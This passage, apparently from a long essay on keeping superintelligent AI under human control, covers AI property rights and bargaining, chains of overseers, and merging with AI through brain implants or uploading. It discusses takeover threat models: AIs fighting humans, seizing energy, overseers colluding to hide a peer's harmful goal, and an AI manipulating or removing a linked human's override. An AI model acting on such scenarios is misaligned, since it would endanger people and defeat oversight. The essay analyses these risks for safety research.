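Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to delete it. A right not to be deleted might help, but it takes about as much from humans as it gives the AI. To keep the peace this way, the AI must get more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can be met if humans can extract 5,000 from an AI that doesn't resist, but not if they can extract only 3,999, because the two shares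 must total more than 4,000. The AI may also doubt that humans will go on honouring a right that takes so much from them.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI that needs computing power could design a vaccine in exchange for some. Humans and AIs can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce thousands of small bargains. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful attack. An AI with property also has something to lose, so fines and other penalties begin to deter it.

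The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only mean more bargains were needed, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each side sees a 0.1 per cent chance after every bargain that trade will end for good, the bargains are worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 in total on average, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trade is worth more than attacking only if that chance is below 0.06 per cent.

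Trade also doesn't remove the danger of a war that neither side wants. An AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading, so it should still fight, and the same goes for humans. To avoid war, each side has to believe that the other will trade. The law may help by setting shared expectations, and Salib and Goldstein give it that role where it can't compel anyone.

Their answer to the problem of the horses is comparative advantage. Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees. She pays Betty $300 to do them, although Betty takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that is better than humans at everything might still pay them to look after its computers, so that it can use its computing power for something it values more.

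Salib and Goldstein admit that this works only if humans don't use up what the AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips can still employ people, because people don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would have good reason to seize the power stations and let people starve.

For the same reason, they would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their abilities secret, since each could upset the balance of power. Their proposal covers AIs of moderate power, for which a war with humanity would be a serious risk. They think it might also cover some superintelligent machines, if humans stayed useful to them for long enough. But if a machine could reliably overpower humanity and needed nothing from it, these rights would give the machine no reason to avoid war.

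### A chain of overseers

Armstrong proposed a way for people to supervise a machine they can't understand. People would check a machine only slightly more intelligent than themselves. That machine would check another slightly more intelligent than itself, and so on up to the superintelligence. No overseer would have to judge a mind far beyond its own.

But one failure can break the whole chain. If ten links each hold with probability 0.95 and fail independently, all ten hold with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. For the whole chain to be 95 per cent reliable, each link would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable. Unlike an extra barrier, which makes a box safer, an extra link gives the chain another place to fail. Extra links help only if they narrow each gap in ability enough to make the individual links much more reliable.

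*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows. Language models played four games in which a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent. In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In the others, a judge decides who is right in a debate, an inspector looks for hidden faults in code, and a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story. The researchers measured general ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

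They then calculated how often a chain with the best number of links would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for hidden faults and 9.4 per cent for the escape story, and all fell further as the gap grew. The debate figure is only slightly above the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin.

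These numbers are rough because the researchers measured only single contests and calculated the chains by multiplication, which assumes that each link fails independently. The models were also following instructions to deceive, in simplified games, and much stronger models have appeared since. More encouragingly, in three of the four games, all but the search for hidden faults, extra ability helped the guards more than their opponents, so keepers may be able to choose kinds of oversight that favour the guards.

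Keepers would also have to use the chain again for each new generation of machines. Engels and colleagues point out that if any failure means losing control permanently, the risk builds up quickly. A procedure that works 90 per cent of the time has less than an even chance of working seven times in a row.

### Collusion and the first link

An overseer might also see a problem and hide it. If the fourth machine in a chain discovers that the fifth has a harmful goal much like its own, it can report that all is well, and the third machine may have no other way to find out. The study of "peer preservation" among AI models suggests that a machine might protect another even without sharing its goal. The keepers could put several overseers at each level and compare their reports, but similar overseers may tell the same lie.

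The scheme also depends on the first machine, the only one that people check themselves. If it deceives them, they will trust a second machine, and then a third, without good reason. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that building a trustworthy first machine is necessarily easier than building a trustworthy superintelligence. People would have a better chance of understanding the first machine, but it would still be somewhat cleverer than they are, and a small fault in its judgment could grow as each machine passed it on to the next.

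### Machines policing one another

Hall and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted machines to watch their equals instead of their superiors. Hall expected many kinds of AI to exist, with the moral ones keeping the dangerous ones in check. Goertzel proposed a community of roughly equally intelligent machines that would stop any member that began to go wrong. The community might notice the start of an intelligence explosion sooner than humans would, and no member would have to understand a mind much greater than its own.

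Using machines to police other machines works against a few bad ones but not against a fault that most of them share. Say that each of 100 machines has a 10 per cent chance of having a harmful goal. If those chances are independent, about 90 good machines can police about ten bad ones. If all 100 are copies of a single design, there is a 10 per cent chance that every one of them is harmful, including those doing the policing. They might then unite against humans, who would pose little threat to them. It may not even be clear whether to count them as many machines or one, because copies that share information and have the same goal can behave like a single machine.

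Variety makes a shared fault less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the machines will stay equal. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that even a network a hundred times more intelligent than all of humanity might meet a more sophisticated machine that it couldn't stop.

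## Merging through brain implants

Boxes, off switches, rewards and chains of overseers all leave people trying to restrain or bargain with something stronger than themselves. If people could merge their minds with machines and become as capable as any machine, they would no longer need to control something stronger. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the aim as a level playing field, where gains in machine ability do no harm as long as humans can make the same gains.

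The most direct route to merger is a brain-computer interface, which passes signals between a brain and a computer. Surgeons have implanted these devices in a small number of paralysed people, who use them to move a cursor or produce speech. Supporters of merger hope that later versions will make healthy people more intelligent.

### Chalmers's four futures

Chalmers saw four possible places for humans in a world with much more intelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans and machines would have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lived in a virtual world. Chalmers expected many people to dislike this, since it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, humans would live among the machines as lesser beings. He thought this might not be workable, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster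 than people, and he feared it would make human lives much less significant. It might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he still much preferred a world in which humans were the machines' peers.

That left integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by copying them into computers and enhancing the copies. Chalmers's first maxim for getting through an intelligence explosion was "Human-based AI first (if possible)". If that failed, he recommended building machines with human-friendly values.

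Chalmers arrived at integration by ruling out the alternatives, which gives people a reason to want it but doesn't show that they can have it. His objection to inferiority is also partly a matter of taste. Hanson's retirees, who live on their property among far more capable neighbours, would be inferiors in Chalmers's sense, and plenty of real retirees seem happy. But they depend on their neighbours' restraint, whereas a peer could defend herself. Safety is therefore a better reason for integration than significance, but it is harder to achieve, because someone who is the machines' equal this year will need another upgrade to be their equal next year.

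### From amplification to "the merge"

Vinge had suggested something similar in 1993, in the same essay as his fast prisoner example. He called it intelligence amplification, and he counted every improvement in people's access to information as a small step towards it. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He expected amplification to be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a mind from scratch, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems.

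Other writers wanted a closer connection. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, one proposed gradually replacing body parts with mechanical ones until person and machine had merged, and another proposed linking an AI directly to a brain so that the two became one entity. Warwick, who in 2002 tested a link between a computer and a nerve in his own arm, suggested enhancing humans by making them cyborgs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected brain-computer interfaces to come first, then tiny robots inside the brain, and finally uploading. He is still pursuing the first stage. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup whose interface would use nanoparticles that people snort instead of a surgical implant, as Oreskovic reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

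Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 and has presented it as a contribution to AI safety. The blogger Tim Urban explained Musk's reasoning in a 2017 article, and niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* quotes the central passage. A person's limbic system produces hunger and other drives, while the cortex does most of the thinking. Yet a hungry person says "I'm hungry" and doesn't attribute the hunger to her limbic system. Musk thinks an AI could become "a tertiary layer that feels like it's part of you". Its owner would feel that she had solved the problems it solved, and disagreeing with it would feel like arguing with herself, as people do when they want to put off work they know they should do.

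Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a different reason in *The Merge* (2017). He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, so everyone should want "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, humans would serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one.

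Altman also thought the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and when, while social media and search engines determine how they feel and what they think. He said the merge could involve electrodes in the brain, or just everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. These are odd examples to offer as reassurance, since he admitted in the same essay that he had found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do, and had become badly addicted to the internet before he fought back. If that is an early stage of merging, people can lose control to machines while merging with them.

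In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman had co-founded in a personal capacity. The company raised about $252 million and wants to build a device that is "much less invasive" than present implants and carries more information, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* describes its work as early-stage research. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI promises a natural way for anyone to "seamlessly interact with AI" but does not claim that such a device would keep a superintelligence under control.

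Altman's public language has softened too. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", which The Nation (2026) contrasted with his earlier talk of merging with machines to survive them. The two statements are compatible if the tools are implanted in people's brains, but most tools that make people more capable leave them separate from the machine.

### What the argument needs

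niplav looked for a clear public account of how merging would make AI safe and found none, which was worrying when Musk had built a company on the idea. Four premises seem necessary:

1. Engineers can build a good enough link before anyone builds a superintelligence that people can't control.
2. The link raises human ability enough to match such a machine.
3. The human part stays in charge of the combined mind.
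4. The combined mind keeps human values.

It is hard for a merger to keep the person in charge, preserve her values and make her a match for a superintelligence all at once. A modest implant, such as one that improves memory, would leave her in charge and probably leave her values alone, but it wouldn't make her capable enough. Adding a vast artificial mind might, but then most of the thinking would happen outside her brain. Defenders of merger therefore need a way for the person to keep authority over a machine that supplies nearly all the ability, which is also what the makers of any superintelligence want.

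### Upgrading a living bird

Chalmers allowed for merger before or after the first superhuman machines. People might enhance themselves and become the first superhuman minds, or machines might come first and enhance people because their designers had made them want to. In the second case, the designers would already have given a superintelligence good goals, so merger would be a benefit of having solved the control problem. Altman's essay faces the same difficulty because, as Hudson (2017) pointed out in *We're not in the merge*, it assumes that the machines will want to bring people with them.

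Yudkowsky thought that machines were likely to come first. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he said it is much easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to upgrade a living bird until it can carry passengers, while keeping it alive and healthy. Like the bird, a brain did not evolve to be easy to modify. Programmers can restore an earlier version of an AI as often as they like, but a surgeon can't do the same for a brain if a change goes wrong.

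A supporter of implants can reply that connecting a brain to an AI may be far easier than improving the brain itself. This makes the timetable more plausible, since companies are already building the AI. But the AI would then do the thinking, and the person connected to it would not obviously be in control.

Even the connection takes a long time to develop. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024, about eight years after Musk founded the company. By November 2026 the company had worked with more than 30 participants and had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. The trial may admit people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human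 Brain* that the implant remains experimental and that a successful trial would not automatically allow Neuralink to sell it. If the number of users doubled every year from 30, it would take about 15 years to reach a million. These early users have severe disabilities, so the operation's risks may be worth taking for them. A regulator would want much stronger evidence of safety before allowing the operation on healthy people.

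AI may speed up the development of implants, and OpenAI expects it to accelerate Merge Labs' work in bioengineering, neuroscience and device design. Modest AI could do that without creating a new danger. But if people need a superintelligence to design an implant good enough to match it, then before they have merged, they have to trust it to design a device that goes inside their heads. Good's proviso is circular in the same way, because it requires the machine to be docile enough to explain how to control it.

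Supporters can also answer that the alternatives look no easier. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, warns that limits on the technology would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and says it is hard to see how people will keep their grasp on the world without a faster fusion of human and machine. That is a reason to work on implants, but it doesn't make them arrive sooner.

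### How much a better link would add

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that implants would do much for healthy people. Surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and people can get most of the benefits from machines outside the body, for example by looking up a fact on a screen. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large region of the brain interprets them. More data would not make a person think or learn much faster unless engineers also improved the parts of the brain that interpret it. Brains also can't simply load each other's knowledge as computers exchange files, because each brain develops its own way of representing ideas.

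niplav lists some gains that a screen can't easily provide. An implant might let someone hold 11 items in mind at once instead of about seven, or remember things more reliably. It might even let her send a complicated mental model to a colleague without having to explain it. The last of these would be the most valuable, and Bostrom's point about private representations applies to it directly. A translating program might get round the difficulty by learning how each brain represents things, but it would then need to understand both people's thoughts in considerable detail.

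Musk has long argued that people put out information too slowly to keep up with AI. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimated that people work at only around 10 bits a second in activities as different as typing, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. They concluded that the brain's processing sets the limit. If so, an implant that bypassed the fingers would leave most of its capacity unused, and they suggested that Musk could use a telephone instead.

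This evidence isn't decisive, because the tasks measure what people can deliberately express, and a person may have many half-formed ideas that she never expresses. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), by the neurotechnology company Aleph, cites experiments that reconstructed what people were looking at from brain scans. So a link can pick up more than a person types or says. But a camera would have recorded the same scenes more accurately, and nobody has shown that an AI could use such signals to make a person reason better.

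### What implants can do in late 2026

Neuralink's N1 implant is about the size of a US quarter and has more than 1,000 electrodes on dozens of threads, each thinner than a human hair, according to Fortune (2024). A surgical robot inserts the threads into the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns the signals for intended movements into computer commands. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that 39 per cent of the electrodes worked in the second patient's implant and that Musk put the share in Arbaugh's at 10 to 15 per cent. It also quotes his forecast that later devices would beat existing records by orders of magnitude.

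Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, used to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth. With the implant he can plan a chess move and carry it out by thought. The device is a remarkable help to him, but it reads what he intends to do with a cursor, and he still does his own thinking. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, overstates this when it describes him as the closest thing we have to a cyborg, with AI "fused right into his brain".

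Speech through brain implants has improved quickly. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS had produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and about one word in 17 wrong, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). Neuralink plans to recruit about six people for the study, which mainly tests safety. A month earlier, Paradromics (2026), a rival company, announced that its first participant had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by telephone in words she chose herself. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes how researchers in the BrainGate project showed that a participant with a spinal cord injury can type by trying to move their fingers.

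The table puts these results on one rough scale. The cursor rates are the published ones, from Popular Science and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The text rates are based on five characters per word and about one bit of information per character, the usual estimate for English, and don't account for errors.

| Task | Reported result | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied people using a mouse | | 8 to 10 |
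| Cursor implants, three Stanford participants, 2017 | | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| BrainGate typing | 22 words a minute, 1.6 per cent of words wrong | about 2 |
| Neuralink speech | 75 words a minute, 5.8 per cent of words wrong | about 6 |
| Neuralink cursor, one participant's first week | | over 10 |

In less than a decade, implants have taken paralysed people from a fraction of the usual speed of a computer mouse to slightly above it. That is a great achievement for medicine, but merger needs something else, because a healthy person who had the operation today would gain roughly the abilities her hand already gives her. These results also all concern output, and none involves a machine adding to what the person knows or how well she reasons.

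Paradromics reports a much higher rate, more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and says this is 10 to 20 times the rate in BrainGate or Neuralink trials. That benchmark, on Paradromics' clinical study page, measures how much information the device can collect. A patient may not be able to make deliberate choices at that rate, and nobody can if Zheng and Meister are right. Still, the result suggests that electronics won't be the limit for long.

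Electrodes also reach very little of the brain. Aleph estimates that 1,000 of them capture at most 0.001 per cent of it. Aleph is developing an ultrasound alternative, so it has an interest in making electrodes look inadequate, but its figure is generous to them, since 0.001 per cent of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons is 860,000, or 860 per electrode. Such limited reach is enough to control a cursor because the relevant signals come from a small area. Thinking involves much more of the brain, so a device meant to extend it would probably need far wider access.

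If an AI made a million yes-or-no decisions a second, a person linked to it at 10 bits a second could settle only ten of them, or one in 100,000. A link a hundred times faster would let her settle one in 1,000, if she could think that fast. Supporters can fairly reply that she doesn't need to settle the details, just as a captain can steer a large ship with a few short orders. But that works only if the crew understands the orders and wants to carry them out.

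### The shrinking biological part

Another objection is that even a successful merger would make the human half irrelevant. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought merging people with computers was pointless, because a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the hybrid would barely differ from a pure AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Kurzweil made the same argument, even though he supports connecting brains to computers, and that he thought doing so would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades.

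If the artificial part starts out equal to the brain and doubles every year while the brain stays the same, the brain supplies 1/(1 + 2ⁿ) of the total after n years. That is about 3 per cent after five years, 0.1 per cent after ten and one part in a million after 20. Slower growth only delays this. If the artificial part doubles every two years, the brain's share takes 20 years to fall to 0.1 per cent.

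niplav makes a similar point about supervision. If an implant makes a person twice as good at overseeing an AI, the advantage is gone once the AI becomes twice as capable. Even a hundredfold improvement would last less than seven years against an AI that doubled in ability every year.

But a part that does little of the processing can still have a lot of influence. The parts of the brain that produce hunger and fear are much smaller than the cortex, yet they determine much of what the cortex does. This is the best support for Musk's idea of a third layer, since it shows that a large and clever system can serve the drives of a smaller and simpler one. niplav calls the comparison leaky. The layers of a human brain belong to one organism and evolved together, while an AI might be a more intelligent optimiser with different goals.

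The human may also slow the machine down. Once the AI is better than a person at most of the work, the person limits what the pair can do, because the AI has to wait for her and translate unfamiliar ideas into terms she can follow. A company with merged employees would then be under pressure to let the machines work without them, just as the owner of an AI tool is under pressure to turn it into an agent.

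Sotala and Yampolskiy think much depends on how engineers augment the brain. In principle they could build an extension that works on the same basic plan as the brain and grows into it gradually, so that the person's own way of thinking spreads into the new hardware. The extension would then be part of her, and its growing share would be no more alarming than the growth of a child's brain. Chalmers expected people to abandon the biological core altogether if they wanted to match machines in speed and capacity, so he would see a biological share of 0.1 per cent as a stage on the way. Gradual extension is the most convincing reply to de Garis, but it requires engineers to understand the brain well enough to build more of it, which is much harder than connecting a brain to an existing AI. Yudkowsky's objection about the bird also applies to it.

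### Who decides inside the pair

Connecting an AI to a brain doesn't by itself change the AI's goals. If those goals differ from the human's, she still faces the problem of controlling it. By the reasoning behind Omohundro's chess robot, the AI then has an incentive to remove her, or at least to stop her from interfering.

niplav considers several ways of giving the human half some authority. The AI could show her possible outcomes, read from her brain how desirable she finds each one, and pursue the outcomes she rates highest. It would then have a reason to present them attractively, or to influence the ratings directly. Engineers could instead replace the AI's long-term planner with the human, so that the machine handled only short tasks. That removes the part most likely to produce a dangerous plan, at the cost of limiting the pair to plans a human can make. Or they could let her overrule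 anything the AI was about to do. An AI with other goals would try to get rid of that power, as it would with any off switch.

The connection can also make the person easier to control. A machine that can write signals into her nervous system can influence her more directly than a boxed AI can through a text screen. People have always had to deal with manipulative speech and may have evolved some resistance to it, but nothing has prepared them for manipulation at the level of neurons. Engineers could prevent this by making the link read-only, although the AI would still learn about human psychology faster than it would without the link. But a read-only link can't put new knowledge or skill into her mind. She could give orders faster, but she would still have to learn the results through her eyes and ears.

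Musk's third layer is attractive because the AI's ideas could feel like the user's own, but this creates another weakness. A gatekeeper who reads a message on a screen knows that it came from the machine and can treat it with suspicion. With an implant, she might experience a harmful suggestion as a sudden insight and have no more reason to distrust it than any other thought.

Supporters have two good replies. First, a close connection might make oversight better as well as riskier, because a person who could follow an AI's reasoning as it happened might notice a dangerous line of thought before the AI acted on it. Second, the artificial part doesn't have to be an agent. An implant that stored memories or did arithmetic would have no more goals to impose than a calculator does. But a superintelligent rival would also plan and invent, so the implant would have to help with those things too.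 A person could safely merge with an AI whose goals already matched hers, but someone would first have to solve the problem of giving an AI those goals.

### Whether the person and her values survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that people would survive merging with AI. In *Artificial You* (2019) she examines a view, held by many enthusiasts for merger, that a person is a pattern of information processing and that the material carrying it out doesn't matter. On this view, someone could survive having a neuron replaced by a chip that does the same job. But an upgrade to superintelligence has to change the pattern a great deal, so the same view gives people a reason to fear that they wouldn't survive it. Schneider thinks the view's defenders need to explain how much change a person can survive. She also leaves open whether artificial parts could be conscious. If they couldn't, someone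 who replaced enough of their brain would stop experiencing anything, even if their body went on talking as before.

The natural reply is that people already survive enormous changes. A woman of 50 has different knowledge, memories and wishes from those she had at five, and hardly anyone thinks that the child died. Gradual enhancement might be like growing up, which makes survival more believable if the changes are slow. But the comparison doesn't show how fast is too fast. A volunteer who misjudged the pace might not survive, and her successor might sincerely insist that everything had gone well.

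For everybody else, the successor's values matter more than her identity. Whether or not she is still the same person, she would threaten nobody if she were kind, but might be very dangerous if her values had become worse. Warwick raised the possibility of "cyborg values" different from ordinary human ones, and Sotala and Yampolskiy think that even fairly small changes to how a brain works could produce them. Bostrom worried that people might hand over their skills one at a time to external modules that aren't conscious, until they no longer experienced anything. If such modules gave a large advantage, people who refused them might lose out to those who accepted them, so everyone could end up in a situation that few would have chosen.

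Keeping human values might not be enough either. Some humans have done terrible things with ordinary power, and niplav warns that superintelligent humans might become "drunk with power". A merged person would at least start with a human mind, whose weaknesses people know from long experience. Out of similar concerns, Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss combining cognitive enhancement with moral enhancement, which would use technology to give people better motives, though someone would have to decide which motives were better.

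### Who gets the implant

Merger can't happen to everyone at once. More than 30 people have had Neuralink's implant, and the first devices that make healthy people cleverer will probably also reach only a few. Vinge warned in 1993 that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". A small group of superintelligent humans would pose much the same problem as a superintelligent machine, because people without implants would have no way to check what the group was doing and little chance of stopping it.

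Altman wanted to avoid a conflict between two species, humans and machines, by making them one team. But joining each human to a machine doesn't join the humans to one another, which weakens his argument. Two countries whose generals had merged with rival AIs would still be rivals, with more powerful weapons. If only some people merged, the merged and the unmerged might become two species.

Wide access to implants would help AI developers too, niplav points out, so a device that made everyone better at research would speed up both the building of dangerous machines and the work of making them safe. A company that cared about safety could give its implants only to safety researchers. That might be a large advantage, but it would also create the small, powerful group that Vinge feared. After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav rated interface research about one and a half times as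 valuable as before, but still thought other safety work more promising.

Someone would also have to maintain the implants, and could change how they work overnight by sending out new software, as phone makers do now. A phone's owner can put it away if she dislikes the change, but someone whose implant did part of her thinking might not be able to judge the change without using the altered implant. Removing it would take an operation, and she could lose abilities she had come to depend on. A government or thief who got into the update system would have access to the minds of everyone who used it. Open designs and independent inspectors would help, as they do with other medical devices, if people could still understand the software well enough to inspect it.

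## Merging by copying the brain into a computer

A person with an implant still has a biological brain that has to keep up with a machine. Uploading, or brain emulation, avoids this by reproducing the workings of a particular brain in a computer. The person, or at least something that thinks as she did, would then be a program that people could copy, edit and run on faster hardware.

### Three ways to upload

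Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, described three methods. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave. In gradual uploading, tiny robots enter a living brain and each attaches itself to one neuron. The robot learns to imitate that neuron, takes over its function and moves on to another, until a computer is doing all the brain's work. Nondestructive uploading leaves the original brain intact. Ideally, it would use a scanner that could record every neuron and synapse (a junction where one neuron signals to another) from outside the skull, but Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon.

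Researchers today are pursuing the destructive route in animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps. First, scientists record the activity of the neurons while the animal is alive. Second, after it dies, they slice its brain into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph them. Software traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Third, the scientists build a computer model from this wiring map, adjust it until its activity matches the recordings, and run it, preferably with a simulated body. They need the recordings because the map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each one responds.

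The report also separates emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them for the same reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in her style, but it will probably invent a memory if asked about a part of her childhood that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. This difference matters for control because a simulation of a trustworthy person might behave like her in familiar situations but quite differently in an emergency.

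### Why copies looked safer

The makers of an ordinary AI have to give it good goals, and nobody knows how to write those down. A faithful copy of a kind person's brain would already have that person's goals. The makers could copy these goals without understanding them, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language he can't read.

A copy would also be easier to study and repair than a living brain. Researchers could record every simulated neuron while the copy made a difficult decision, and save a backup before each attempt to make it smarter. This partly answers Yudkowsky's comparison with upgrading a living bird, since researchers could restore the backup if an upgrade failed. They could also try 100 different upgrades on 100 copies and keep the best result. But if the copies can suffer, the researchers would be experimenting on 100 people and discarding 99 of them.

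Finally, a copy could think faster than a biological brain. This led to a proposal to upload a team of trusted people and run them very fast, so that they could work out how to make AI safe before anyone built a superintelligence. At 1,000 times human speed, each member would do 1,000 years of work in one calendar year, and a team of 20 would do 20,000. Even a two-month lead over a careless rival would give each member about 167 years of work.

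The team could use most of that time for mathematics and theory, but experiments on other machines would still run at normal speed. If the team needed to train and test an AI for a month, the wait would feel like 83 years. Nobody knows what several centuries of work would do to a human mind. The organisers could restart tired members from a backup, but the copies would have to learn about any work done since the backup from their predecessors' notes.

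The team would also be hard to supervise because, like Vinge's fast prisoner, its members would have almost a week to think while a supervisor spent ten minutes on a reply. The supervisor would have to rely on their good character. That is safer than relying on an unknown machine's, but no one has tested a person's character under these conditions.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, argues that the team probably could not run nearly that fast. In a detailed emulation, the processors have to update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time and exchange results before the next update. At 1,000 times human speed, they would have a ten-millionth of a second for each update, but a single message across the network takes about ten times as long. The memo estimates that an emulation could run at most about five times as fast as a human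 brain. This limit applies to present computer clusters. A compact machine built for the purpose might be much faster, since light travels 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second.

Cost is another difficulty. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing about $40,000 an hour in total. A team of 20 would then cost $7 billion a year. Running at five times human speed, the team would do 100 person-years of work in that time, which living researchers could do for far less money. Better chips would lower the cost of emulations, but also the cost of AI.

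### Would the copy be conscious, and would it be the same person?

A volunteer for destructive uploading gives up her brain, so she has good reason to ask whether she would survive. Chalmers split this into two questions, the first of which is whether the copy would be conscious at all. Some philosophers think only living tissue can be conscious. Chalmers thinks a system's organisation matters more than its material, and he defends this by considering gradual uploading.

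If engineers replaced a person's neurons one at a time with parts that did exactly the same job, she would go on behaving as before and saying that she is conscious. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that she would stay conscious throughout than that her consciousness would vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one particular neuron would have ended it, which is hard to believe. If it faded slowly, she would at some point have lost, say, all her colour vision while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. The argument assumes that a computer can imitate everything relevant about a neuron, which nobody has yet shown.

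The second question is whether the copy would be the same person. Suppose Dave has a nondestructive upload, which leaves a biological Dave and a digital one. Most people would say the biological one is Dave and keeps his house and his marriage. If the digital one isn't Dave in that case, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain could turn it into him. But if engineers replaced 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month, there would be no obvious month in which he died. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try the destructive kind.

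A copy could help to control AI whatever the answers to the two questions are. A guard protects people by noticing danger and acting on it, so an unconscious copy that reasoned exactly like a careful engineer would find the same flaws in an AI's plan as she would. The answers matter more for who would agree to be scanned and whether people may pause or delete the copies afterwards.

### How far brain emulation has got

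The largest complete wiring map is of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, traced 166,691 neurons. Seven microscopes took 13 months to produce the images, and correcting the software's tracing took about 44 person-years. Even then, the team had matched only 40.1 per cent of the synaptic connections to corrected neurons on both sides. At the same rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would take about 23 million person-years to correct.

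AI is quickly reducing that work. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that photographing a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million and human correction another $7–21 billion. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that newer software had cut the cost of correction to roughly the cost of the images, at least for samples of about a cubic millimetre.

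| Brain or sample | Neurons | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, map | 302 | Traced |
| Female fruit fly brain, map | 139,255 | Traced |
| Male fruit fly brain and nerve cord, map | 166,691 | Traced |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 cubic millimetre, map | about 120,000 | Traced by software, with few neurons corrected |
| Mouse cortex, simulation | 9 million | Inferred by algorithm |
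| Human-sized brain, simulation | 86 billion | Estimated from MRI scans |

The count for the female fly comes from FlyWire, a project in which scientists and other volunteers corrected the tracing. The two simulations in the table are much larger than the maps because nobody traced their wiring. The human-sized one, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), ran 86 billion simple neurons with 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores. MRI scans show the large bundles of fibres that link regions of the brain, but they can't show single synapses. To save memory, the program can regenerate synapses from a rule when needed instead of storing them. This works because the synapses don't record a real person's experiences. To copy a particular person, scientists would have to measure and store that person's own synapses.

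Simulations based on traced wiring are much smaller, but they are better evidence about whether uploading could work. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a model of a female fly's brain and nerve cord in a virtual body. Every neuron follows the same simple equations, and the researchers took all the settings from an earlier model instead of adjusting them to produce the behaviour they wanted. That earlier model had only one free setting, the strength of a synapse, which its makers chose so that the taste of sugar would activate a neuron that moves the fly's proboscis. A wiring map and such crude neurons can therefore produce recognisable behaviour, which is encouraging for supporters of uploading. Computing power is no longer a great obstacle at this scale either, since *FPGAFly* (2026) fits the male fly's 166,700 neurons on one chip.

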